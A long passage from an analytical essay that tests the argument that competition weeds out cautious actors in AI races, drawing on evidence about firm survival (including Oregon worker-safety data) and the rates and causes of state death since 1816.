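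One of Alchian's remarks supports the pessimistic view of AI races. Alchian writes that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to venturesome and lucky people rather than to careful people who gather facts. When thousands of firms gamble, a few will make very large profits, and the most successful firm will probably be one of them. But many of the firms that failed will also have gambled, so the winner's record does not show that gambling improved a firm's chances.

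Long survival is equally weak evidence of merit. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost that lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, though the game involves no skill. A company may likewise have lasted a century because of good policies or luck, and one cannot tell which without knowing how many companies started alongside it.

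### The objections

Edith Penrose argued in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952) that nothing ensures there are more firms than can survive, and that firms try to change their environment as well as adapt to it. For example, a company that finds safety expensive can lobby for a rule that makes its rivals pay for it too. Governments have at least as much power to change their environment, through treaties and export controls.

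Sidney Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, concluded that market selection acts on lasting habits and rules of thumb, and only under conditions that Friedman had left unstated. Profits result from what a firm has already done, and they make a practice more common only if the firm keeps to it and grows. A firm may do the right thing by accident and something else the year after. It may follow a rule that works in a boom and fails in a slump, or its owners may spend the profits instead of expanding. For selection to act on safety, the habit would have to be something like a standing requirement for outside review, which the firm keeps even in a slump.

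### Whether markets remove the less productive

Productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and other inputs, should be the easiest trait for a market to select for, because it directly affects profit. Markets do seem to select for it in American retail. In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector in the 1990s*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) found that nearly all the growth in retail labour productivity came from new shops, many of them part of national chains, replacing much less productive ones that closed.

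The same economists found a different pattern in their earlier work on American factories. They attributed about a quarter of manufacturing productivity growth between 1977 and 1987 to plants opening and closing, and roughly half to improvements inside plants that stayed open.

Markets can also select by letting better firms grow at the expense of worse ones, without any firm closing, but there is little evidence that they do. *Corporate performances and market selection* (Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, 2010) studied manufacturing firms in Italy and France and found that the more productive and more profitable ones grew hardly any faster than the rest. If productivity affects growth this little, firms are unlikely to lose market share over every small cost of safety.

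Daepp and colleagues' data also give reason to doubt that exit steadily removes the weakest companies. If it did, the survivors should become less likely to exit as they age. The hazard rate for American establishments does fall with age, from 20 per cent to about 4 per cent, although this could also be because survivors learn or build up savings. For listed companies, Daepp and colleagues found that the rate stays roughly constant, so an old company is about as likely to disappear in the next year as a young one. Stock-market investors may already have screened out the weak companies, or changing conditions may keep undoing the survivors' advantages.

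Worker-managed firms offer a more direct test of whether a firm has to pursue profit to survive. Employees control these firms, and standard theory expects them to care more about income per worker and keeping their jobs than about total profit. Gabriel Burdín (2014), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms More Likely to Fail Than Conventional Enterprises?*, followed firms in Uruguay and found that worker-managed firms had a 29 per cent lower hazard rate than conventional ones. One plausible reason is that members would rather take a pay cut than close the firm. People who start such firms may also be unusually committed, so the result does not mean that any firm would last longer under worker control. But it does show that firms with quite different aims can survive in a market for a long time.

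### Injured workers in Oregon

The most direct evidence on safety comes from Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020). In *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, they examined more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years and found that those with safe workplaces were generally less likely to survive. Most of the researchers had expected the opposite because they thought a safe employer would attract and keep better workers, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*.

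The researchers linked employment records from 1989 to 2014 with claims for disabling injuries, which kept a worker off the job for at least three days or were likely to cause permanent disability. They chose serious injuries because employers find these harder to hide. An organisation counted as surviving if it kept operating, even under a new owner. Organisations with claims survived up to 56 per cent longer than those without.

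The advantage varied by firm. Among organisations with more than 100 employees, those with claims outlived similar-sized ones without them, until claims reached just over $9 million in a single quarter, which hardly any firm would ever reach. Organisations with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing. High claims costs were more likely to harm young, small or fast-growing firms. Rosbach (2020) notes in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* that these firms have a stronger reason to protect their workers but less money to do so.

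The result concerns injuries, which are an imperfect sign of what a firm spent on safety. A small office may go ten years without a claim while giving safety no thought. Firms whose products are in demand are busier, and busy firms tend to have more accidents. The researchers controlled for growth, output per worker, staff turnover, industry and calendar time, but sometimes only through proxies, and they could not identify why firms with claims lasted longer. A firm that survives longer also has more years in which somebody can get hurt, and any such study has to separate that effect from a real benefit of neglecting safety. The finding is good evidence that the market did not punish unsafe employers in Oregon, but weaker evidence that cutting safety kept them in business.

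Suppose, though, that the largest estimate is right and entirely causal. If 10 per cent of safe firms exit each year and unsafe firms last 56 per cent longer on average, about 6.4 per cent of unsafe firms exit each year. In a population that starts out half safe, with no new firms, the safe share falls to 40 per cent after ten years, 31 per cent after twenty and a quarter after 28. New firms slow this decline further. If half of all newcomers are safe, the safe share never falls below about 39 per cent. So exit alone would not eliminate safe firms, even if several per cent of firms died each year and the penalty for safety were unusually large.

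### When accidents ruin the firm

Some evidence suggests that safety benefits firms. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Getting Workplace Safety Right* cites an official estimate that injuries and illnesses at work cost American businesses about $170 billion a year, but this national total doesn't show whether a guard rail would prevent enough injuries at a particular firm to justify its price. *Are safety and operational effectiveness contradictory requirements* reports that the two goals support each other when a company manages them through a joint system, and can conflict when separate departments handle them. Whether safety work slows an organisation down, as premise 1 of the AI argument holds, therefore depends partly on how the organisation manages it. Pagell and colleagues accept that some firms achieve both goals but conclude that such firms are not the norm.

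Injuries to employees also differ from accidents that threaten the employer. In the United States, compensation insurance spreads much of the cost of an injury across many employers, and the injured worker bears a good part of the rest. But Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, could not pass on the losses from its accident in August 2012. Its staff had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one, where old code began sending unintended orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Investors rescued it within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year. Knight's loss resembles the setback in Han and colleagues' race model, which wipes out the earnings of the team that ignored safety.

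An accident that mainly hurts outsiders can also destroy a firm. In July 2013 a runaway oil train belonging to the Montreal, Maine and Atlantic Railway killed 47 people in the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, and the company filed for bankruptcy the next month. BP was large enough to survive the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 workers and cost the company more than $60 billion. It was still one of the world's largest oil companies a decade later.

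Such cases are too few to reverse the result from Oregon, and rare disasters remove careless firms slowly. A firm whose neglect of safety carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin each year has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding ruin for a decade. If the money it saves also lowers its risk of ordinary failure from 10 to 8 per cent a year, it will outlast its careful competitors on average, even counting the disasters. Careful firms would have the advantage only if disasters were more frequent, or if courts and regulators made smaller failures expensive. A government can change which firms survive, as moving the petrol stations would in Alchian's example. Pagell and colleagues recommend something like this when they call for rules that reward firms for improving safety and survival together.

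In Oregon, the firms that gained most from neglecting safety were large and old, and nationally large firms close least often. Their managers have more immediate reasons to neglect safety than the fear of closing. EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the 'Cost of Doing Business' at Some Companies?* describes research by Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel, who found that managers under pressure to meet investors' earnings expectations may put workers at risk by increasing workloads and spending less on safety. A company can respond to that pressure within a quarter, long before its survival is in doubt.

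## How often states die

In *State Death in the International System* (2004), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal made the first systematic study of how often states die and what makes them more likely to die. Fazal defines state death as a formal loss of control over foreign policy, so a country can suffer a great deal without dying. Somalia had no working central government for most of the 1990s, and Iran's 1979 revolution replaced its whole political order, but both countries kept the legal right to conduct their own foreign relations.

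### What counts as a state and as a death

Fazal took the list of states from the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic effort to collect data on wars. According to WeSIS's *Country codes*, to be on that list before 1920 a state needed more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions of a certain rank from Britain and France. After 1920, membership of the League of Nations or the United Nations was also enough.

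Fazal counts only two of the four kinds of state death, conquest and prolonged occupation, as violent. Break-ups are hard to code. For example, Fazal's 2007 book counts the end of the Soviet Union as a dissolution, but the Correlates of War list treats Russia as the same state as the Soviet Union, with less territory.

If a dead state comes back, Fazal codes it as a new case. Germany's occupation of the Netherlands in 1940 counts as a death, and the Netherlands of 1945 counts as a different state. Kuwait counts as having died when Iraq annexed it in August 1990, although a coalition drove the Iraqis out seven months later. The rule keeps hindsight from shaping the data, since nobody in 1940 knew that the Dutch government would return. It also makes death look more final than it often is. Fazal (2022) estimates in *The Return of Conquest?* that about half of the states that have died violently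 since 1816 later came back.

Selection depends on whether a revived state's old policies return with it. Kuwait's ruling family returned to power in 1991, so the state's death removed very little. The Netherlands had been neutral before the German invasion and joined NATO in 1949, but neutrality ended only because the revived state decided against it.

### The rate before and after 1945

Fazal's 2004 article counts 50 deaths among 202 states, 35 of them violent. These figures come from Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of anonymous study notes on the article. Nine members have left the Correlates of War list since the end of 1945:

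| Year | State | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1958 | Syria | Merged with Egypt, then left the union in 1961 |
| 1964 | Zanzibar | Merged with Tanganyika to form Tanzania |
| 1975 | South Vietnam | North Vietnam conquered it |
| 1990 | Kuwait | Iraq annexed it |
| 1990 | North Yemen and South Yemen | Merged with each other |
| 1990 | East Germany and West Germany | Merged with each other |
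| 1992 | Czechoslovakia | Split into two states |

Only South Vietnam and Kuwait died violently. West Germany is on the list because the project gives united Germany a new entry, though most people would say that West Germany absorbed East Germany. Fazal would add two more violent deaths, Afghanistan and Iraq, because the American occupations after the invasions of 2001 and 2003 meet the definition even though the United States did not want either country's land.

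If the article's 50 deaths include these nine, 41 states died between 1816 and 1945, 33 of them violently. Calculating a hazard rate also requires the number of state-years, with each state counted once for every year it existed. The Correlates of War list had 23 members in 1816 and has about 195 now. It averaged a little over 40 members through 1945 and about 150 since, which gives roughly 5,500 state-years from 1816 through 1945 and 12,000 from 1946 through 2025.

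| Period and type of death | Deaths | State-years | Share dying per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1816–1945, all deaths | 41 | 5,500 | 0.75% |
| 1816–1945, violent | 33 | 5,500 | 0.60% |
| 1946–2025, all deaths | 9 | 12,000 | 0.075% |
| 1946–2025, violent | 2 | 12,000 | 0.017% |
| 1946–2025, violent, with Afghanistan and Iraq | 4 | 12,000 | 0.033% |

These rates are approximate, but two checks give similar results. Fazal wrote in 2022 that a state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now. One death every three years among 65 states is about 0.5 per cent a year, a little below the estimate in the table. In the article's own statistical model, which accounts for each state's power, alliances and position, the chance of violent death after 1945 is about 6 per cent of what it was before. The rough method gives almost the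 same ratio for the years up to 1992, when the article's list of deaths ends.

At the old rate, about 70 states would have died violently since 1945. Two or four deaths are few to estimate a rate from, and luck could have kept the number down. But even if the true rate were three times the lower estimate, it would still be less than a tenth of the old rate.

The old rate of 0.75 per cent a year averages two bursts of state deaths with long quiet periods. Most of the deaths before 1946 happened during the unification of Italy and Germany between 1859 and 1871 or in the conquests and occupations of 1936 to 1945. Only about ten happened outside those years, a rate of around 0.2 per cent a year. A state was therefore much safer in 1890, and in far more danger in 1940, than the average suggests.

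Before 1945, a state's yearly risk of violent death was close to the 0.5 per cent risk of bankruptcy or liquidation that Daepp and colleagues' figures imply for listed companies. Waltz's comparison between states and large firms was therefore reasonable for the world his generation grew up in, but the rate for states had already fallen sharply by the time he published it in 1979.

### A longer list of states

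The Correlates of War list leaves out many of the states that were most likely to die. Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011*, object that it requires diplomatic relations with Britain and France, and that its size rules exclude many mid-sized states before 1920. Fazal notes that Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh and Punjab but never set up diplomatic missions there, and that the lack of a mission often preceded an invasion, so a list that requires such missions leaves out states that Britain was about to conquer.

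Griffiths and Butcher's alternative has looser criteria than Fazal's. *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths 2020) requires a population of at least 10,000, autonomy over that population, and sovereignty that is either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant international actors. This produces 482 states between 1816 and 2016, more than twice Fazal's number. As in Fazal's data, a state that disappears and later returns is counted again, so the Balinese kingdom of Gianyar appears three times.

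The second version of the dataset added 120 states that the first had missed, including the free city of Frankfurt, which Prussia annexed in 1866, and the kingdom of Benin, which British troops captured in 1897. All 120 had died by the end of 1944. They account for about 5,960 state-years in the dataset, so their death rate was 2 per cent a year. That overstates the danger to small states in general, because the first version already included small states that survived. But adding just these 120 to the Correlates of War list raises the total death rate for 1816–1945 from 0.75 to 1.4 per cent a year.

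Adding the same 120 states does not change the rate since 1945, because none of them survived to 1945. A broader list could include two states that are not on the Correlates of War list: Hyderabad, which India took over by force in 1948, and Tibet, which China took over in 1950–51. Counting both, along with Afghanistan and Iraq, would give six violent deaths and a rate of about 0.05 per cent. A longer list therefore makes the fall after 1945 look steeper, since it adds many deaths before 1945 and very few after.

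### The survival of micro-states

Very small states have survived, though they would be the first to go if military competition weeded out weak states. J. C. Sharman (2015), in *War, Selection, and Micro-States*, treats their survival as evidence against theories in which war selects for effective states. More than thirty members of the United Nations have fewer than a million people. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has no army, and Liechtenstein has had none since 1868, when it disbanded its army, so neither can owe its survival to keeping up in an arms race.

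Weak states die far less often now than in the nineteenth century, and this must be mostly because stronger states behave differently. Poverty and remoteness may protect a micro-state like Tuvalu, but they don't explain the survival of Brunei, which has fewer than half a million people, large reserves of oil and gas, and a much bigger neighbour on every land border. Nor would they help other countries whose territory or technology is worth taking. Being small didn't protect the minor states of the nineteenth century either, as the fate of the 120 shows.

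Micro-states are poor evidence about great powers, which have more enemies and more to lose. But they do show that states can survive today without copying the military methods of the strongest, which contradicts an assumption behind the argument that competition weeds out cautious states in an AI race.

### Why the conquest of whole states became rare

In *State Death*, Fazal attributes the decline mainly to a norm against conquest, a shared rule that one state may not take another's land by force. The League of Nations Covenant included the rule in 1919, governments renounced war in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, and the United Nations Charter repeated the prohibition in 1945 with stronger American backing.

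The best evidence for this view is that powerful states kept invading others but mostly stopped absorbing them. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and installed a friendlier government without claiming Hungarian land. Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978. If states had merely become less willing to fight, invasions and annexations should have fallen by similar amounts. Annexations fell much further, which suggests a constraint on taking land in particular. A foreign army can still remove a government, and this can change a state's policies even when the state survives.

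The book also credits American power, because the United States did much to enforce the rule. The clearest case is Kuwait, where an American-led coalition reversed the annexation. The United States also refused for half a century to recognise the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and all three regained independence in 1991. But American enforcement does not explain every case. African governments agreed in the 1960s to keep their colonial borders because they feared endless claims against one another, and most Latin American states had settled their territorial disputes by the 1930s, before the United States began enforcing the rule globally.

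Nuclear weapons offer a different explanation. State deaths used to cluster around great-power wars, and no two great powers have fought a full-scale war with each other since it became possible for both sides to have nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has died by conquest. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads, which protected it against invasion but did not stop it from breaking up from within. Yet most states have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that would use them on their behalf, and they have survived too. A nuclear arsenal can also protect an invader. Fazal points out that Russia's weapons are one reason no coalition has driven it out of Ukraine the way one drove Iraq out of Kuwait.

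Apart from the occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq, violent state death did not become more common after 1991. It should have if the Cold War had been stable mainly because there were only two great powers.

Nationalism may have made conquest harder to sustain. Fazal finds that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of whether a dead state is later restored, and argues that few occupations achieve their long-term political aims. Invaders often misjudge how much resistance they will meet, as Russia did in 2022. But nationalism was already strong across Europe when Germany overran most of the continent between 1938 and 1941, so it does more to explain why conquests fail than why governments stopped attempting them.

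Land has also become less valuable compared with trade, skills and investment, which states can gain without conquest. Erik Gartzke argues that modern states seldom prosper by expanding their territory. But Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) found that a ruthless occupier could still extract a great deal from an industrial economy, as Nazi Germany did in western Europe. Oil also remains as easy to seize as ever, so the falling value of land does little to explain why small oil producers survive.

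These causes are hard to separate statistically because the Charter, American dominance and nuclear weapons all arrived in 1945. Comparing regions may help more than comparing periods. In *How States Die*, Douglas Lemke widens the definition of a state to include "territorial contenders", groups that control territory without international recognition, such as Somaliland. A chapter of that book, *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), covers only the developing world and finds that death became less likely after 1945 for contenders but not for recognised states. One would expect the reverse if a norm protected recognised states. The chapter concludes that Fazal's finding does not hold when the developed world is excluded.

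Two problems weaken this evidence against the norm. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch notes in a review of the book that Lemke counts a state death when a territorial contender replaces a government. A rule against taking a neighbour's land was not meant to stop rebels from winning a civil war. The developing world also had few recognised states before 1945, so there is little earlier record for comparison. But the chapter identifies a weakness in the usual explanation. Much of the fall in Fazal's data comes from Europe, where the deaths of 1938 to 1945 were concentrated, and Europe after 1945 had American troops and nuclear deterrence as well as a norm.

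The date of the norm is also in dispute. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, questions whether it is a product of the order built after the Second World War, and points to restraint about conquest among nineteenth-century imperial powers. If such restraint existed then, a great many states that it did not cover still died in that period.

How long state death stays rare depends on which explanation is right. A norm that depends on American support could weaken within a single presidency. Nationalism and the economics of land change over decades. Nuclear deterrence will last as long as the weapons work and the states that own them cannot protect themselves from a nuclear attack.

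### Small seizures continued

States kept taking land even as state death became less common. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, collected new data on attempted conquests and found that attempts to take whole states became rare, while attempts to take part of a state remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised.

The way states take territory also changed. Before 1945, they often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small area quickly and tried to avoid a war over it, a tactic known as a fait accompli. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. The tactic still risks war. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, when they had about 1,800 inhabitants and a few dozen British marines, and lost the war that followed. In 1999, Pakistani troops occupied mountain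 posts near Kargil that Indian soldiers had left for the winter, and India fought for two months to get them back.

Altman concludes that the risk of war restrains states more than a norm against conquest does. Seizures of small, undefended places have not declined, although such a norm should protect a small island as much as a capital city. Most of the evidence for the norm is also weaker under the new data. Altman's 2026 book *Taking Territory* extends the argument (Dickey Center, *Dan Altman*, 2026). Fazal's explanation can still hold in a narrower form, in which governments treat the elimination of a recognised state as far worse than the seizure of a reef. The two views make similar predictions about state death, because eliminating a whole country breaks the norm and almost guarantees a war.

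A state that loses an island survives with its government and weapons programmes intact, though the seizure can frighten the government into changing its policy.

### Conquest in December 2026

Ukraine is still a state, almost five years after Russia's full-scale invasion. Russia occupies about a fifth of its territory and claims to have annexed Crimea and four other regions, but the government in Kyiv runs its own foreign policy. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls the invasion an outlier among recent violations of the norm against conquest, because Russia tried to capture an entire sovereign country. It warns that other powers may be tempted to wage wars of conquest if Russia keeps pieces of Ukraine, especially with international recognition. Fazal argued at the start of the war that a limited land grab might do more lasting harm to the norm, if the world accepts it, than a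 larger one that the world rejects.

One political community did disappear during this period, the self-declared republic of Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan retook the region in September 2023 after a day of fighting, nearly all of the Armenian population fled, and the republic dissolved at the end of the year. No UN member had recognised it, so the rates above exclude it, though Lemke's definition is broad enough to cover such cases.

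The United States now threatens other states as well as protecting them. Gartzke lists Greenland, the Panama Canal, Canada and Gaza as places that President Trump has publicly talked of acquiring. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed an American takeover of Greenland, then withdrew the threat within days and said the United States would not use force. Of the four places, only Canada is a state. Taking Greenland would shrink the Danish kingdom without ending it. If Venezuela took the roughly two-thirds of Guyana that it claims, Guyana would also shrink but survive. A Chinese conquest of Taiwan, by contrast, would count as a violent state death, because Taiwan is on the Correlates of War list of states despite its exclusion from the United Nations.

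Governments have made another kind of death less likely. Low-lying countries such as Tuvalu could lose most of their habitable land to the sea, and lawyers used to question whether a state without territory was still a state. Under a United Nations declaration, states keep their statehood even if rising seas flood them. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice similarly held that a state does not necessarily cease to exist when it loses one of the elements of statehood. Tuvalu has also signed a treaty in which Australia recognises its continuing statehood and gains a say over its security agreements with other countries. In exchange for that recognition, Tuvalu gave up some control of its foreign policy, the complete loss of which Fazal counts as state death.

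### What would count as a rise in the rate

Threats, seizures of islands and puppet governments may be warnings, but they are not state deaths. Neither are partial annexations, such as Russia's in Ukraine. The count should also exclude mergers and break-ups, since East Germany's end is little evidence of the danger of conquest.

With 195 states, the lower estimate of the post-1945 rate implies about one violent death every thirty years, and the higher estimate, which includes Afghanistan and Iraq, implies one every fifteen. The chance of at least one in any decade is therefore between 28 and 48 per cent, so a single conquest, even one as grave as a conquest of Taiwan, would not show that the rate had risen. Three violent deaths of recognised states within ten years would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that is between 0.5 and 3 per cent if the rate has not changed. At the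 rate of the quieter years before 1945, about four states would die violently per decade, and at the average rate for the whole pre-1945 period, about twelve would.

This test is flawed because deaths in a single war are not independent. One great-power war could kill three states in a month, as Germany's invasion of the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg did in May 1940, without showing whether the danger would outlast the war. The test is also slow. A conquest would be an earlier sign if the conqueror absorbed a whole recognised state, held it for several years and won acceptance from most other governments. The nearest case since 1945 is Vietnam, where the North conquered the South in 1975 and the unified country joined the United Nations in 1977.

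## Which states die, the cautious or the reckless

Even a few deaths could make caution rarer among states if nearly all the states that died were cautious. No dataset classifies dead states by how carefully they tested their weapons, but researchers have compared dead and surviving states by location, strength, alliances and territorial disputes. Their results on strength matter most here, because the argument about AI is that caution slows a state down, which weakens it and leads to its death.

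### Location and strength

Fazal's 2004 article uses event-history analysis, which compares the states that died in a given year with those still alive and estimates how much each characteristic multiplies the risk. The main danger was being a buffer state, which lies between two long-standing rivals. Fazal drew lines between the outer borders of each pair of rivals and counted any state inside the zone as a buffer, unless an ocean separated the rivals. Fazal found that a buffer was about 2.4 times as likely as another state to die violently in a given year, and about 3.1 times as likely to die by any means. The pattern held when the deaths of the Second World War were excluded.

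Strength made little difference to whether states survived. Fazal measured it with an index of each state's share of the world's population, industry and military resources, and calls the link between power and survival "tenuous". Alliances had no clear effect either. Among buffer states, stronger ones were slightly less likely to die overall but no less likely to die violently.

Rivals may destroy a buffer state even when each would be content to leave it independent, because neither can be sure that the other will respect it, so each has a reason to move first. One of Fazal's examples is Poland, which Russia, Prussia and Austria partitioned between 1772 and 1795. After losing a third of their territory in 1772, the Poles did much of what a realist would have advised. They made an alliance with Prussia in 1790 and adopted a constitution in 1791 that promised a stronger government. Russia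 invaded the next year, partly to undo the reforms, and Prussia abandoned its ally and took a share of the land. In the later book, Fazal argues that buffers survive only in rare cases, when something limits their neighbours' resources or incentives.

This is awkward for the claim about AI. Even if safety work does make a state weaker, weakness barely raises its risk of death.

The finding about strength is less solid than it looks, though. The states missing from the Correlates of War list are mostly small ones that stronger states conquered, so the list makes weakness look safer than it was. The number of deaths is also small. If half of all states shared some trait, at least 24 of the 35 violent deaths in Fazal's data would have to be among those states before chance became an unlikely explanation. The trait would therefore have to roughly double the risk of violent death. If caution raised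 that risk by only 20 or 30 per cent, the effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

Later studies agree that location matters but disagree about territorial disputes. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen 2012) found that involvement in a territorial dispute reliably predicts state death. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of Lemke's book, found no support for the idea that such disputes explain both why some states are buffers and why those states die. It found strong support for the claim that being a buffer is dangerous, and it also reports that buffers lose more of their wars. The disagreement matters because a government has some control over a dispute, which it can settle or drop, but none over the country's location.

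If buffer states happened to be more careful than average, their deaths would make caution rarer only by drift, that is, by chance. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, are not buffers. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, lies between them, but Fazal's rule would not count it as a buffer because an ocean separates the two rivals.

### Four neutral countries in 1940

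The legal scholar John Setear (2005), in *Room for Law*, puts even more weight on geography. Setear compares the two waves of state deaths before 1946 to punctuated equilibrium, a pattern in evolutionary biology in which short bursts of change interrupt long quiet periods. Setear thinks a state's position mattered more in those waves than the finer points of its foreign policy. Rendall quotes Setear asking whether Switzerland and Sweden really conducted their affairs with so much more "aplomb" than Belgium and Norway that only Belgium and Norway deserved to fall to Germany.

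The comparison works well because all four countries were neutral when the war began. Belgium had given up its military agreement with France in 1936, hoping to stay out of a war, and had mobilised some 600,000 soldiers. Germany invaded anyway because Belgium was on the way to France. It invaded Norway to gain the coast and protect the route that carried Swedish iron ore to German factories. Sweden kept selling the ore and let German soldiers on leave cross its territory, so Germany got what it needed without conquering the country. Switzerland had mountains, a large citizen army and rail tunnels that Germany wanted intact.

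Setear's example slightly understates the role of policy, since Sweden's concessions and Switzerland's preparations probably helped deter invasion. But invading either country was already unattractive to Germany, whereas Belgium lay on its route to Paris. No concession short of letting the German army through would have spared Belgium from invasion.

If deaths come in waves, what a state needs to survive can also change from one wave to the next, and selection can make a trait common only if it helps in war after war. For example, being outside the German lands protected small states well against Bismarck but very little against Hitler.

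Rendall reports two objections to a reply realists could make, that harsh selection long ago already removed the states that ignored power politics. First, selection in the distant past cannot remove a state that abandons power politics later. Second, the reply assumes that the same traits have favoured survival for centuries. The reply fails for AI because states in 1700 and 1870 had no software testing policies for selection to act on.

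### What happened to the would-be conquerors

Selection may instead remove reckless states. Coalitions defeated Napoleon, the Kaiser, Hitler and Imperial Japan, which suggests that a state can cause its own death by taking too many risks with its neighbours. Each of these regimes fell, but the state did not always die.

| Would-be conqueror | What happened to the regime | What happened to the state |
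| --- | --- | --- |
| Napoleonic France | Fell in 1814 and again in 1815 | Survived, with roughly its borders of 1790 and foreign troops on its soil until 1818 |
| Imperial Germany | Fell in 1918 | Survived, without its colonies and about 13 per cent of its European territory |
| Nazi Germany | Fell in 1945 | Died under Allied occupation; two new German states emerged in 1949 |
| Imperial Japan | Gave way to a democratic constitution in 1947 | Died by Fazal's definition; regained control of its foreign policy in 1952 |

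France recovered fastest, rejoining the councils of the great powers three years after Waterloo. In 1918 Austria-Hungary, which had started the war by attacking Serbia, fared worse than its ally Germany and broke up into several states as it lost. Japan is a borderline case of state death. Its ministries kept working under the occupation and Emperor Hirohito kept the throne until 1989, but the American-led occupiers controlled its foreign relations for almost seven years.

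State death did remove recklessness in Germany and Japan. The occupiers dismantled both armed forces and set out to change how each country was governed, and Japan's constitution still renounces war. In Kuwait, by contrast, the old rulers came back. But German and Japanese policy changed because the victors chose to change it. A victor who cared only about land or reparations could have left a defeated country's attitudes much as they were.

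Defeat also looks less like a special penalty for aggression once the aggressors' neighbours are counted. Germany, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union did most of the conquering between 1935 and 1945, and two of the four died. On the Correlates of War list, about 15 of the 25 other European states lost their independence between 1938 and 1945. Attacking other countries was therefore about as dangerous as being near a country that did. Most of the victims regained their independence because the coalition won, but Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did not regain theirs until 1991, and the Soviet Union, which had annexed them, ended the war larger than it began.

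Punishment also took years. Rendall notes that extreme nationalism helped Germany and Japan mobilise in the 1930s and later contributed to their encirclement and defeat. Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931 and surrendered fourteen years later.

Restrained states have survived fairly well by comparison. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all dropped out of great-power competition, and Rendall observes that they survived while stronger states collapsed, although Germany occupied the Netherlands for five years. Rendall mainly argues that risk-takers are more likely to reach the top, but the evidence on survival slightly favours states that stopped competing.

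Shiping Tang argues in *Social evolution of international politics* (2010) that the international system as a whole has evolved from an offensive realist world into a defensive realist one. Offensive realists think that a state makes itself safer by gaining power at the expense of others, while defensive realists think that such attempts usually backfire. Tang thinks each theory is right about a different era. Conquest left fewer and larger states, which were harder to conquer, so attackers failed more often and governments learned from the failures.

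The part about size fits the years since 1945 poorly, because many tiny states have appeared and survived. Learning fits better, but it happens when surviving states change their minds, which doesn't require more states to die. Rendall accepts that states have tended to become more defensive and explains this mainly by the spread of democracy. In both explanations, the trait that declines is aggression, not carelessness about safety.

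### The American renunciation of biological weapons

Weapons programmes are a closer parallel to caution about AI. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of American stocks and limited research to defence. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its programme into the largest in history. Much of the work took place inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, but in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had been responsible.

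Restraint in arms and safety need not go together. Nixon's decision was an act of restraint, because the United States gave up a whole class of weapon. The leak at Sverdlovsk was a safety failure. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who heard the story from colleagues, workers removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. The American programme also had fatal infections before 1969, including two deaths from anthrax at Fort Detrick in Maryland in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union could have run its illegal plants carefully.

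The United States kept its independence and its rank, even though its main rival, the Soviet Union, cheated on biological weapons for two decades. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, so on a simple count the restrained state survived and the unrestrained one died. But biological weapons had almost nothing to do with the break-up, so in evolutionary terms the outcome was drift rather than selection for restraint.

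The United States also gave up little by abandoning biological weapons. American officials doubted that the weapons would be reliable in battle, and they already had a nuclear arsenal to deter attack. They also saw that a cheap way to kill many people would help poorer countries more than it helped their own. The case shows that a great power can abandon a weapon on its own during an intense rivalry when it has little need for it. This is unlikely to reassure a government that expects AI to decide the next war.

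After the accident, the Soviet government covered up the leak, continued the programme and built a new anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Secrecy spared it most of the political damage. If a state can release anthrax over one of its own cities and carry on as before, ordinary failures of weapons testing are unlikely to threaten its existence.

### Ukraine's nuclear warheads

Ukraine seems to be the clearest evidence that restraint is fatal. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory. John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that it should keep a nuclear deterrent against Russia. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

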